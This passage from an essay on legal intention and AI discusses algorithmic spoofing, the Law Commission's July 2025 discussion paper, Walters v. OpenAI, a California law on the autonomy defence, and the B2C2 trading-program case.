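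Objective standards work well for accidents, but some offences depend on purpose. A trader who spoofs, for example, places orders to mislead other traders, planning to cancel them. Honest traders cancel orders too, so placing and cancelling orders isn't enough to show an offence. Ashton and Franklin argue that if we refuse to identify intent in algorithms, we can't enforce certain laws, particularly those against deception. A presumption of intent would help only if courts could still distinguish a spoofing program from one that cancels orders because prices have changed.

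The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, published a discussion paper on AI in July 2025. The paper considers how rules that require knowledge or intention could apply to AI systems, and warns that sometimes nobody may be liable for the harm these systems cause. It raises the radical option of giving some AI systems legal personality, as the law already does for companies. The paper is meant to start a debate and doesn't recommend any reform.

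Recent law has dealt with parts of the problem. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), an American radio host sued because ChatGPT had produced a false claim that he was accused of embezzlement. A court in Georgia ruled against him, partly because he had no evidence that OpenAI knew the claim was false or had recklessly ignored that possibility. The court considered the company's state of mind, not ChatGPT's. In California, a law in force since January 2026 prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that it caused the harm autonomously, but the law doesn't settle whose intention counts when a program has learned what to do.

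### Responsibility without intention

If a delivery driver injures someone at work, the law can make his employer pay, even though the driver has intentions of his own. So the fact that B2C2 is legally responsible for its program doesn't show that the program had no intentions. Nor would a law declaring that a program had an intention give it one, since a law could make even the greeting program a legal person without changing its code.

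Thorley said that the trading programs had no minds, but he didn't need a theory of mind to decide a contract dispute. He said he would develop the law only as far as the facts required, and he declined to say what the precise legal relationship is between computers and the people who program or control them. His remark that the programs don't know why they do things is a reasonable objection to calling them agents, but showing that nothing can intend without such knowledge would take further argument.

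Suppose a rival of B2C2 ran an identical copy of Boonen's program, but had chosen the fallback price believing that only a mistaken buyer would ever pay it, and hoping to find one. If a buyer was then mistaken about a term of the contract, the majority's test could make the rival's trade void while leaving B2C2's in force, even though the two programs would make the same offers in the same markets. As with the two thermostats, the two copies might have different purposes on an account based on history, such as Millikan's, but on the other accounts only the people who set the price differ.
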